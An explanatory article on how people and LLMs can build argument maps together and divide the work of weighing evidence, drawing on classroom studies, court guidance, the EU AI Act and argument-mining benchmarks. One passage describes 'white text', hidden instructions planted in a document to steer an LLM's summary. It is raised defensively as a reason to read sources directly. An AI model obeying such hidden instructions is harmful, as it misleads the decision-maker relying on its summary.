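# How people and AI can map arguments and weigh evidence together

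## What an argument map is and what AI adds to it

An argument map is a diagram of a claim, the reasons and objections that bear on it, and the links between them. People draw these maps because it is often hard to see from prose how a piece of reasoning fits together. They used to draw them by hand or with drawing software. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to produce and analyse it on request, can now draft the whole map.

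Here is an argument in two sentences: "The council should close the old footbridge. Last month's inspection found cracks in its main beams." On a map, the first sentence is the claim and goes in a box at the top. The second is a premise, a statement that someone offers in support of another statement, and goes in a box below. An arrow, called the inference link, runs up from the lower box to the upper one and shows the step from the premise to the claim.

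But cracks are a reason to close the bridge only if cracked main beams make a footbridge dangerous. The argument depends on that statement but doesn't include it, so it is an implicit premise, or unstated assumption. The mapper writes it in a third box beside the second, often with a dashed border to show that it is not in the text. The mapper could also add that councils should close dangerous bridges. How many unstated premises to add is a matter of judgement, and mappers differ.

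An objection is a statement that someone offers against a part of the map. To draw it, the objector has to choose which part, whereas saying "I disagree" in a council meeting leaves that unclear. "Closing the bridge would add a mile to the walk to school" is an objection to the claim. "The inspector looked at the wrong bridge" is an objection to a premise. "The council could prop up the beams and keep the bridge open" is an objection to the inference link, because a person can accept that the beams have cracks and that such cracks are dangerous without agreeing that the bridge should close.

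Now suppose an engineer adds that almost nobody has used the footbridge since a new one opened upstream. This supports closure whether or not the beams are cracked. The inspection finding and the rule about cracked beams, however, support closure only together. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) give the usual convention in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. Statements belong to a single reason when each must be plausible for either to support the conclusion, and to separate reasons when they support it independently. If the inspector did look at the wrong bridge, the reason about cracks fails even though the rule about beams is true, but the reason about low use still supports closure.

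Suppose two premises each have an 80% chance of being true, and the chances are independent. If the premises work only together, the reason they form has a 64% chance of being sound (0.8 × 0.8). If each supports the claim separately, there is a 96% chance that at least one is true (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). One true reason may not settle the matter, but a person who draws the wrong structure can be badly overconfident even if every box on the map is accurate. Cullen and colleagues list mistaking either structure for the other among the common errors students made in their course. Twardy (2003), in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, reports that maps often exposed this confusion, which made it much easier for students to fix.

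### Where the maps came from

Argument mapping dates back to at least 1826, when Richard Whately suggested in a logic textbook that students draw arguments as trees. Few people did, possibly because mapping a complex argument took so much writing and rewriting. After finishing a treatise on the law of evidence in 1904, the American jurist John Henry Wigmore became convinced that it lacked something and developed a system for charting legal cases. His charts used shapes for facts, claims, explanations and refutations, and lines for the reasoning between them. Lawyers had almost forgotten the charts by the 1960s, but scholars of evidence later revived them.

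The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made the inference link itself something to argue about. Earlier diagrams, such as those Monroe Beardsley published in 1950, had an arrow from reason to conclusion and no place for anything that might justify the arrow. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) Toulmin surrounded the claim with further roles. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, illustrate them with a city that is debating protected bike lanes:

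- The claim is that the city should add the lanes.
- The data (many later writers call them grounds) are that streets with protected lanes have fewer cyclist injuries.
- The warrant is the rule that makes the data relevant: safer infrastructure reduces cyclists' crash risk.
- The backing supports the warrant and not the claim. Here it is transport safety studies and design guidelines.
- The qualifier limits the claim, for instance to busy urban corridors.
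- The rebuttal states where the claim may fail, such as a street where losing a traffic lane would hold up emergency vehicles.

In the footbridge map's terms, data are premises, a warrant is very often an implicit premise, and a rebuttal is a kind of objection. A plain map has no separate box for the qualifier, which is usually included in the wording of the claim.

Design theorist Horst Rittel and Werner Kunz developed the issue-based information system, or IBIS, for what Rittel called wicked problems, ill-defined planning problems where the parties do not agree on what the problem is. An IBIS map starts with a question (an issue). The possible answers (positions) go under the question, and each position has arguments for and against it, any of which may raise a new issue. IBIS suits a group that has not yet settled what it is deciding, but it is less useful for testing whether a particular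 argument holds up.

Software followed, starting with IBIS programs in the 1980s. In the 1990s Tim van Gelder and colleagues in Melbourne began a series of programs, Reason!Able and later Rationale, that let people write and edit full premises inside the diagram. By 2013 there were more than 60 argument-visualisation systems.

### Whether mapping improves reasoning

Nearly all the evidence comes from university classrooms, and none of the trials described here involved AI. Cullen and colleagues ran the best controlled study of whether the skill carries over to other reasoning. Between 2013 and 2017 they taught a 12-week seminar at Princeton to 105 first-year students in seven classes of fifteen. The students mapped passages from philosophy papers in twos and threes, mapped more texts at home, and revised their maps after feedback. The researchers also recruited 56 other first-years for comparison,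 focusing on those who had wanted a place in the seminar but not got one. Both groups took Logical Reasoning forms from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of term. The LSAT questions look very different from the course exercises, so a gain on them suggests the skill transferred.

Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, while the controls answered about half a question more. The gap between the groups was 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), which is between a medium and a large effect by the usual rule of thumb. In a second comparison, a grader who didn't know who wrote each essay marked 15 from the seminar and 44 from a parallel lecture course. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher (0.26 to 1.48).

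This result should be discounted somewhat. Princeton's enrolment system ruled out random assignment. The seminar group also started about 1.5 questions behind, which left it more room to improve. Adjusting for starting scores reduced its advantage from roughly 2.1 questions to 1.5. More seriously, the controls had no special training in argument, so Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the diagrams from the effect of small classes, constant feedback and a lot of practice.

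A smaller trial did try to separate them. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2011) divided 81 psychology undergraduates among a course taught through mapping, one taught through hierarchical outlines (indented lists of points and sub-points) and no course. Each trained group beat the untrained one on some skills, and there was no significant difference between mapping and outlining. With about 27 people per group, only a large difference would have shown up, so this is weak evidence that the two are equal. But a memory experiment in *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) had a similar result. Students who built a map of a text recalled far more of it than students who summarised it (d = 1.30, in standard deviations). Those who built an outline also did much better than the summarisers (d = 0.84), and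 the mappers' lead over the outliners was not significant. Perhaps the benefit comes from sorting statements by what supports what, and boxes and arrows are one way to do that.

Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, reports larger gains. He pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses and found an average gain of around 0.7 standard deviations, rising to 0.85 in the fifteen most intensive. He estimates that students gain about 0.11 from a semester at university alone. He also developed the leading software, and his figures compare students before and after a course, with no control group. That design probably inflates the gain only slightly. A meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching in general, summarised in Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), found an average effect of 0.39 in one-group studies and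 0.30 in true experiments.

A bigger worry is that most earlier mapping studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Cullen and colleagues consider a poor measure. They cite studies in which students took both this test and LSAT questions, and the gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. The field hasn't become much more rigorous since. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, of which 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. It seems fair to conclude that an intensive course built around mapping improves reasoning, but that nobody has yet shown that the diagram itself causes the improvement.

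### What a map costs, and what an LLM changes

Even if mapping helps, few people do it, mostly because it takes hours of skilled work. Cullen and colleagues designed their seminar to give students at least ten hours of practice a week, or about 120 hours over the term, with three instructors in the room for every fifteen students. Van Gelder (2006), in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains*, complained that outsiders who tested his method kept leaving out the practice and then, predictably, failed to get the same results. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also means that people who practise only a little should not expect much benefit.

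Software removed the tedium of redrawing boxes, but people still had to do the hard part, which is reading the text to work out what the author claims, which statements belong together and what the author leaves unsaid. In his 2015 chapter, van Gelder observes that philosophers can find it surprisingly difficult to map even a short text, and that instructors with strong mapping skills are in short supply. A council officer who has to read a forty-page consultant's report before a Thursday meeting won't have time to map it.

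An LLM can quickly draft an argument map by pulling claims and premises out of a document, suggesting implicit premises, and writing objections that the document doesn't address. Earlier programs could also extract arguments, but Vink and colleagues note that LLMs need much less tailoring to each task. Their system, GroundWork, shows one way the user and the LLM might divide the work. It breaks uploaded documents into Toulmin's roles and keeps the result fixed. The user builds a working argument on top, and the LLM can propose additions, which take effect only if the user accepts them. Each box also carries a record of where it came from.

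The draft may still misrepresent the text. In the footbridge case, for example, the inspection report might describe hairline cracks in the paint on two beams, while the LLM's box reads "The inspection found cracks in the main beams". The box is clear and in the right place, so users would have to go back to the report to catch the mistake. An accept button gives them a chance to do this, but they may accept the box without checking. Vink and colleagues' study of four professionals is useful for seeing how experts work with such a tool, but it is too small to estimate how often users would accept an inaccurate box.

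Another, less obvious drawback is that the gains from making maps may not carry over to reading them. The students in the classroom trials built maps themselves, but the decider (the person who makes the final judgement and answers for it) may only read a map that the assistant, the AI system helping with the work, has already drawn. Dwyer also tested ready-made maps. People who read one recalled more of the argument straight afterwards than people who read the same argument as prose, but they did not understand it any better, and the advantage in recall did not last well. That advantage was also smaller for arguments of 50 statements than for arguments of 30, the opposite of what Dwyer had predicted. His readers had had only a 50-minute introduction to maps, so practised readers might do better.

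### Why this matters for overseeing AI

AI systems increasingly give people conclusions they could not have reached themselves, such as a security review of code that no one on the team has read in full, or a verdict on several thousand pages of evidence. Someone still has to decide whether to act on the conclusion. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system whose work the supervisor could not redo. A convincing explanation is a poor reason to accept a conclusion, since an LLM can also write one for a wrong answer.

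A map might help because checking a step in an argument is often easier than finding it. Someone who could not have put the argument together may still be able to confirm that a page contains the figure the assistant took from it, or notice that the figure is for a different year. The person making the decision can also reject a single premise and see which conclusions depend on it, rather than trusting or distrusting the assistant as a whole.

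How much this helps depends on whether the decider can judge the individual steps. Some steps in a technical argument will be beyond a layperson, even when the argument is broken into forty boxes. Small doubts also add up. A person who is 95% sure of each of twenty premises that must all hold should be only about 36% sure of the whole set, if the doubts are independent. A map also doesn't show what the assistant left out. A reviewer could check every box on the footbridge map against its source and never learn that a second inspection, a week later, had found the beams sound.

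## Deciding what the person does and what the AI does

Anyone who works with an assistant has to decide which parts of the job to give it. Take a fictional city that has brought in a 30 km/h speed limit in its centre. A transport officer's memo says that the limit cut injury crashes there by 40%, and that the council should extend it to all residential streets. The 40% comes from a police count, which fell from 50 crashes to 30 in a year. The file behind the memo also holds:

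- a newspaper report of the police count
- crash figures for a comparison district without the limit, which fell from 48 to 36
- hospital figures for people treated after crashes on the same streets as the police count, which fell from 42 to 40
- a page that says traffic volume did not change
- another page that says a bridge closure removed a fifth of through traffic.

The city's head of transport must decide whether to recommend the extension to the council. She has the memo, the file and an LLM.

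### Seven tasks

The work between the memo and her recommendation breaks down into seven tasks. An organisation could instead divide the work by case, for example by letting the AI settle the cases where it is confident and sending people the rest, but that is no help with a single memo. A sensible division here would be:

| Task | Who drafts | Who checks | Who may overrule | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
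| Framing the question | Head of transport | Assistant, by suggesting other questions | Head of transport | The question determines which evidence matters, and she knows what the council can do |
| Finding evidence | Assistant | Officer, by opening each source | Head of transport | Searching is slow for people, and checking a find against its source is quick |
| Drafting the map | Assistant | Officer, against the memo's text | Head of transport | Correcting a draft takes less time than making one |
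| Proposing assumptions | Assistant | Head of transport | Head of transport | An LLM can suggest many candidates cheaply, but some will be irrelevant |
| Flagging faults | Assistant and officer, separately | Each checks the other's list against the file | Head of transport | A false alarm costs minutes, and a missed fault may ruin the recommendation |
| Weighing | Head of transport | Assistant, as a critic | Head of transport | The weights depend partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be |
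| Deciding | Head of transport | A colleague who reads her reasons | The council | The council can hold her to account |

Framing is easy to overlook because the memo already contains a question, whether to extend the limit to all residential streets. The head of transport might do better to ask how the city can prevent the most injuries with the money it has. Pedestrian crossings and speed humps would then be options too. An assistant can suggest this broader question, but it won't know that the council has already refused to pay for speed humps unless someone tells it.

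Several courts have recently published views on how judges may share their work with AI, and like the table, they favour using AI in the early stages. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) summarises a speech in which Menon broke judging down into its parts. He thinks the case for AI is strongest where it acquires information, weaker where it analyses the information or proposes an outcome, and weakest where it writes the reasons.

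Quebec's courts draw a similar line. Their guidelines, which Vernier (2026) describes in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »*, let AI help with "descriptive selection" (reporting who said what and in what order) but require judges to do the "normative selection" (deciding what is relevant or credible) themselves. For the memo, an assistant would be doing descriptive selection if it reported that one page lists traffic volume as unchanged and another states that a bridge closure removed a fifth of through traffic. The head of transport should decide which page to believe.

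Canadian courts disagree about the tasks in the middle of the table. Quebec's guidelines advise against any use of AI to analyse the facts. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, issued more permissive guidelines in October 2026. Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that judges may use AI to look for inconsistencies in evidence, but that the council classes this as high-risk and requires independent verification. Neither set of guidelines allows AI to assess credibility.

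The more permissive rule seems right for a city memo, because the head of transport can dismiss a bad flag after a few minutes with the file. Faults that the assistant doesn't flag are a bigger danger, since someone who receives a list of three problems may well assume there are no others. That is why, in the table, an officer also searches for faults separately.

A fair objection is that these rules rest more on principle than on measurement. If an LLM weighs evidence better than the head of transport, leaving the weighing to her makes the recommendation worse whenever she rejects good advice (under-reliance). Some official advice does depend on how good the models are. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, recommends against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots do not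 produce convincing analysis. That judgement was about the chatbots of October 2025 and will carry less weight as models improve.

The argument from accountability doesn't have this problem. Quebec's guidelines point out that generative AI "is not subject to any form of accountability" (quoted in English in Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning*). The council can question its head of transport and, if necessary, dismiss her. It can stop using an assistant but can't make the assistant answer for a child hurt on a residential street. This is a good reason to leave the decision with her, but a much weaker reason to keep the assistant's view of the evidence from her. In the table, the assistant therefore criticises her weighing once she has done it.

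### What responsibility requires

Giving the head of transport the last row of the table makes her responsible in name only unless she can find out when the assistant is wrong and do something about it. For that she needs access to the sources, the competence and time to check them, the authority to reject the output, and a record of her reasons.

The guidance for England and Wales is a useful test of these conditions because it is detailed and current. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026) confirms that the October 2025 version is the latest and that a newer statement from the senior judiciary accompanies it. On access, the guidance states that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." For the head of transport, this means opening the police and hospital figures as well as reading the boxes on a map.

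A recent case in Quebec suggests why. According to Global News, the newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, raising suspicions that the judge had used generative AI. Whatever the cause, anyone who tried to look up those cases would have found the problem.

Reading the source also gives some protection against tampering. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guidance warns about "white text", which is instructions hidden in a document, for example in white letters on a white background, so that an LLM can read them but people can't see them. A consultant who wanted the limit extended could use this to steer the assistant's summary. If the head of transport reads the document herself, she won't see the instructions, but she might notice that the summary doesn't match the visible text.

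Being competent to check the AI's work is harder. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) repeats his defence that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. This is a sensible standard, but it rules out much of what people would like an assistant to do. The head of transport can recognise a wrong crash total, but she may not be able to tell whether the comparison district is similar enough to the centre for its figures to be meaningful. If she can't, she needs a statistician to check that step.

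The time needed for checking gets too little attention. The newer statement requires judges to review, verify and approve every AI output they use in their work, but a rule like this doesn't give them more time to do it. At three minutes a box, checking a map of forty boxes takes two hours. A decider with twenty minutes will check about six and trust the rest. She would do better to choose those six deliberately, starting with the premises that are essential to the claim, than to work down from the top until time runs out.

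Most deciders have the formal authority to reject an assistant's output, but office procedure can discourage them from doing so. If the head of transport has to write a page of justification whenever she departs from the assistant's draft, and nothing when she accepts it, she will probably accept it too often. Asking for a sentence or two either way would be fairer.

Courts differ most over how much they must disclose about their use of AI. Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026) describes a Philippine framework that requires court staff to state which AI tools they used, why, and with how much human oversight. The English guidance doesn't generally require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Mach's *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (2026) explains that Canada's new guidelines treat a judge's use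 of AI much like help from a law clerk, which judges don't usually have to disclose. Under the same guidelines, though, courts as institutions should explain which AI tools they use and how they oversee them.

The lighter rule is defensible for judges because they usually give reasons, and an appeal court can find a flaw in those reasons without knowing who or what helped draft them. A city official may make a recommendation without giving reasons, and she may have no specific rules to follow. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Public Decision-making* notes that Canada has few public rules on how administrative decision-makers use AI. The head of transport should therefore keep a short note of which sources she opened, which of the assistant's proposals she rejected, and why she reached her conclusion. If crashes go up after the extension, the city can use the note to find out which step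 failed.

The European Union has put some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
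- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" must also separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

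None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The original date for these systems was 2 August 2026. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. An assistant that helps an official think about a speed-limit memo probably falls outside the high-risk fields, so Article 14 is at most a model for this city.

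Article 14 is a good model for authority because it covers ignoring the system as well as stopping it. But it has no provisions on how long the person gets to check the output or on recording why she agreed with it. Its treatment of over-reliance (following the assistant when it is wrong) is also limited. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the head of transport could know about automation bias and still not open the hospital figures at six the evening before the meeting.

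### When to bring the AI in

A person's freedom to reject an AI's draft is worth less once the draft has shaped their thinking. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, made this point in a lecture reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of 'gradual drift' towards AI justice*. She said that judges are not fully independent if "hidden dependencies" influence their answer before they have finished working it out for themselves.

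Some judges already work in an order that avoids this, at least for one narrow task. According to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), judges who need an anonymised judgment first write the judgment in the normal way. The AI then suggests changes, which the judge can accept or ignore.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the order matters. They recruited 400 people in the United States through the online research platform Prolific and excluded seven. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused, in return for an end to lawsuits and future liability. Participants had seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with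 the company's founder, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

Some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. Within each time limit, the researchers randomly assigned people to have access to a chatbot running GPT-4o for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot had all seven documents and could answer questions about them. Essays earned a point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

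| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

One-sidedness is the gap between the number of arguments for the offer and the number against it, so lower is more balanced.

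People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when they had 10 minutes and the worst when they had 30. There is strong evidence that the effect of chatbot timing depends on the time available (p < 0.001), but weaker evidence that early access helps when time is short or hurts when it isn't. With 10 minutes, both groups that started with the chatbot clearly beat the group that got it at the end, but neither clearly beat the group with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The abstract's claim that early access "impaired" performance when there was enough time is therefore stronger than the comparison between groups supports.

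The more convincing result is that the extra twenty minutes did little for people who had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who got the chatbot at the end scored 3.9 points higher, and people without it scored 3.0 points higher. The gain was only 1.2 points for people with continuous access, and about 0.7 for people with early access, which could easily be chance.

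Zhi and colleagues found a possible explanation in logs of what people did. In the 30-minute condition, people with continuous access saw an average of 6.7 valid arguments in the chatbot's answers, more than any other group, but included only 4.4 in their essays. Compared with people without the chatbot, they opened fewer documents while writing (2.4 against 3.6) and were worse at judging which sources were trustworthy (34% right against 44%). Few of them seem to have asked the chatbot to do the whole job. The most common uses were checking or clarifying facts and summarising documents, so even modest help may have narrowed what they considered afterwards.

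People who got the chatbot for the last 10 of 30 minutes made about as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the offer before they got the chatbot, and they then added about two arguments for the offer on average. People with continuous access were just as balanced but made fewer arguments. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same regardless of when they had the chatbot, so a decider probably can't rely on noticing the effect herself.

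This is one experiment with a single task, done by paid volunteers who had no stake in the outcome. The score counts arguments, so a person could score well and still make a bad decision. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one would probably give better answers, but it is less clear that these would help people who already had more good arguments on their screens than they used.

The experiment gives reasonable support to the rule that people who have enough time should write down a first judgement unaided, then use the assistant to look for what they missed. If they are really short of time, they should use it from the start. The main gain from judging first is balance, since late access did not improve the essay score compared with no access. People in a pilot without a time limit took about 20 minutes. The rushed participants had half that time, and the others had one and a half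 times that.

The head of transport would read the speed-limit memo and the file herself, then write a few lines on whether she thinks the limit caused the fall in crashes, how sure she is, and what would change her mind. Meanwhile, the assistant can search for more documents, but it should hold back its summaries and draft map until she has finished. If the recommendation is due in half an hour, she should open the map straight away and spend most of that time on the sources behind its most important boxes.

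## Turning a text into an argument map

Once the head of transport has written down her first judgement, the assistant can show her its draft map of the memo. The argument takes up five sentences:

1. So far the city has tried the 30 km/h limit only in its centre.
2. Police recorded 30 injury crashes there in the first year of the limit, down from 50 the year before.
3. The limit has therefore cut injury crashes by 40%.
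4. The council should extend it to all residential streets.
5. The annex contains a street plan.

Argument mining is the task of turning sentences like these into a map. The assistant first splits the text into statements. Each sentence of this memo is one statement, but "Crashes fell, so the council should act" contains two. The assistant then drops anything that isn't part of the argument, such as sentence 5, and labels what remains as claims or premises. Next, it links the statements that bear on each other (2 to 3, and 3 to 4) and marks each link as support or attack. Both links here are support. Finally, it connects each box on the map to the passage it came from so that a person can compare the two.

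Real systems often add steps or skip them. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests for LLMs, assumes that every statement is exactly one sentence, which makes scoring easy but leaves the splitting untested. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with many more steps. It finds the main conclusion and asks an LLM which statements support or attack it. It repeats the question for each of those statements, and so on down the map, then goes back to place any that are left over. Optional steps merge duplicates, rewrite statements so that each makes sense alone, propose implicit premises, and decide whether premises work together or separately. Another step checks whether an attack is really aimed at an inference link.

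Rewriting makes a map easier to read but harder to check, because a program can no longer search the source for the exact words in each box. The simplest solution is for each box to hold both the rewritten statement and the original passage. Vink and colleagues keep the extracted boxes fixed in GroundWork, so a user who decides that a box misreports a document records this in the working argument instead of changing the box. A city that kept such records could later count how often its assistant had misread a file.

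### One pass or several, tree or graph

An LLM can also do the whole job in one go. *Graphionale* (2026) prompts it to find the claims, rewrite them, sort them into premises and conclusions, add implied premises where necessary, and connect everything with arrows. The arrows can only show support, so the map would have had no proper place for an objection if the memo had mentioned one.

Drafting the map in one pass is quicker and cheaper, but the person sees the result only after early mistakes have affected the later steps. If the assistant drops sentence 2, for example, it can't link sentence 2 to anything. In a step-by-step system, the person can restore the sentence before the linking begins. In *ArgueMapper Assistant*, Lenz and Bergmann offered three annotators both methods. The annotators made little use of the one-pass version and preferred to fix problems between steps. Lenz and Bergmann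 left the testing of one-pass drafting for later work, so this shows only what the annotators preferred. The choice hardly matters for a five-sentence text, but going step by step seems sensible for a long report.

The person also has to choose a shape for the map. In a tree, every statement except the main claim supports or attacks exactly one thing. Trees are easy to draw and read, and the memo fits one well. But the file's page about the bridge closure attacks two things. It challenges the link between sentences 2 and 3, because less traffic might explain the fall in crashes, and it challenges the page that gives traffic volume as unchanged. In a tree, the officer would have to leave out one of these objections or draw the box twice, and might later correct one copy and forget the other.

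A general graph lets one box bear on several others, but it can also contain circles, where a conclusion supports its own premise. Pirozelli and colleagues therefore allow any graph without circles, which is probably the best choice when the evidence comes from several documents.

### How accurate the drafts are

Most studies compare an LLM's map with one that people made and report an F1 score. F1 combines precision (how much of what the LLM found is right) with recall (how much of what was there the LLM found), and a perfect score is 1.

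Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 textbook arguments averaging only 332 characters. They ran GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but their main tables give a single set of scores without naming the model. The system identified the main conclusion in 92.5% of cases and got 81% of links right. The figure for links overstates the system's accuracy because it excludes arguments where the system and the textbook had fewer than two statements in common. A simpler version scored far lower on two standard datasets, one of medical trial abstracts and one of student essays.

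In *Swiss4Arg*, Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) used material closer to a city memo, the official brochures for 53 Swiss federal votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Twelve students labelled 2,881 passages and linked them. GPT-5.4 then did the same without seeing any labelled examples. It received the text already split into passages, along with each brochure's main claim.

| Texts | Finding statements (F1) | Labelling statements | Finding links |
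|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook arguments (Pirozelli and colleagues) | 0.76 | not scored | 81% correct |
| Medical abstracts (same study) | 0.60 | F1 0.28 | F1 0.21 |
| Medical abstracts, correct statements supplied | supplied | F1 0.62 | F1 0.52 |
| Student essays (same study) | 0.33 | F1 0.23 | F1 0.004 |
| Student essays, correct statements supplied | supplied | F1 0.63 | F1 0.23 |
| Swiss brochures (Conrad and colleagues, GPT-5.4) | supplied | 60% correct | 43% correct |

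The essay scores are very low partly because of how the scoring works. An LLM that starts a statement one word early gets no credit for the statement or for any link to it. The Swiss result avoids this problem and is still poor. GPT-5.4 named both the right target and the right type of link for 43% of the passages it had already labelled correctly.

People don't agree perfectly on these tasks either. Conrad and colleagues measured agreement among the students with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Alpha was 0.55 for labels and 0.62 for links.

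Conrad and colleagues also trained SwissBERT, a much more specialised model, on part of the brochures and tested it on the rest. It labelled 87% of passages correctly, so GPT-5.4 probably struggled with labels largely because nobody had shown it how these annotators distinguish claims from premises. Training helped much less with links. SwissBERT got 49% of them right, again counting only passages that it had labelled correctly.

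### Why links are harder than statements

Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that finding statements is the main bottleneck, since their scores rose so much when they supplied the correct ones. In *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026) likewise consider the boundaries of statements the neglected problem and believe work on classifying links is more advanced. That may be right for a system that has to match a reference exactly. The head of transport, however, will care about a misplaced arrow, not a box that begins one word early, because a misplaced arrow changes which conclusions lose their support when a premise turns out to be false.

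Linking is harder partly because there are so many ways to get it wrong. A text with 20 statements has 190 pairs of statements, and if its map is a tree, only 19 of those pairs are linked. An LLM that wrongly links one in ten of the other 171 pairs will add about 17 false links, almost as many as the real ones.

This also helps explain some much better results. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025) reports an F1 of about 0.8 for deciding whether one statement supports another, attacks it or does neither. But the test supplied the pairs of statements, and about 60% of them were linked, whereas nearly all pairs in a whole document are unlinked.

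To map a link, an LLM also has to find the statements at both ends. If it finds three quarters of the statements and its misses are independent, it will have both ends of only about 56% of the links. Writers also often don't mark links. The word "therefore" shows that sentence 3 of the memo rests on something, but no such word in sentence 4 shows that it rests on sentence 3, so the reader has to work that out from what the sentences mean.

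Ambiguity doesn't seem to fully explain why GPT-5.4 missed links, because people could often agree on the ones it missed. The Swiss students agreed with each other slightly more about links than about labels.

### Why one text can have several good maps

Even so, all twelve students gave the same label to fewer than a third of the passages. They disagreed mostly over whether something was a claim or a premise. This is unsurprising because many statements are both. Sentence 3 of the memo, for example, is a conclusion drawn from the police count and also a premise for the recommendation, so anyone labeling it must choose arbitrarily if the scheme allows only one label per statement.

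Mappers also differ in how finely they divide a text into statements. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system often kept as one statement what the textbook had split into two, with no difference in meaning. Two people who judged the maps, allowing for other reasonable readings, rated them between 2.85 and 2.96 out of 3 on all five criteria, which included completeness and faithfulness to the text. These were very short arguments, but the contrast suggests that scores against a single reference map understate how usable a draft is.

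LLMs also map the same text differently. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2024), in *A Hybrid Human-AI Approach for Argument Map Creation From Transcripts*, gave three models the same speech by Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank. In the extracts they print, GPT-3.5 organised the speech around inflation, GPT-4 added the euro's record over 25 years, and Gemini Advanced made the euro's success its main position. Those models are old, but Pirozelli and colleagues still saw considerable variation between runs of the models they used. They suggest generating several maps and choosing the most coherent.

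Not every map is acceptable, though. A useful test is to suppose that a premise is false and see which conclusions lose their support. If the same conclusions lose support in two maps whichever premise is tested, the maps differ only in style. If the results differ, the officer should go back to the text, and if the text doesn't show which map is right, the head of transport should see both.

### What goes wrong

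Invented content was obvious in early attempts. In *Generative AI for Critical Analysis* (2024), Buckingham Shum described asking Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, to map an open letter calling for a pause in building large AI models. The map looked professional, but it classified some premises under types of argument that don't exist, such as "argument from responsibility". One box summarised a point about researchers, whom the letter never discusses.

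The faithfulness rating of 2.92 out of 3 in Pirozelli and colleagues' study suggests that newer models invent less, at least on short texts, but they still invent some things. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash add details to 112 correct maps, including the type of each argument. They told it to use a standard classification but didn't give it a fixed list of types. In 24 of the maps it used types that weren't in the classification, the same mistake Bing Chat made. When they gave it a fixed list, for example for the type of each statement, it never went outside the list. Mappers who want particular categories should therefore list them.

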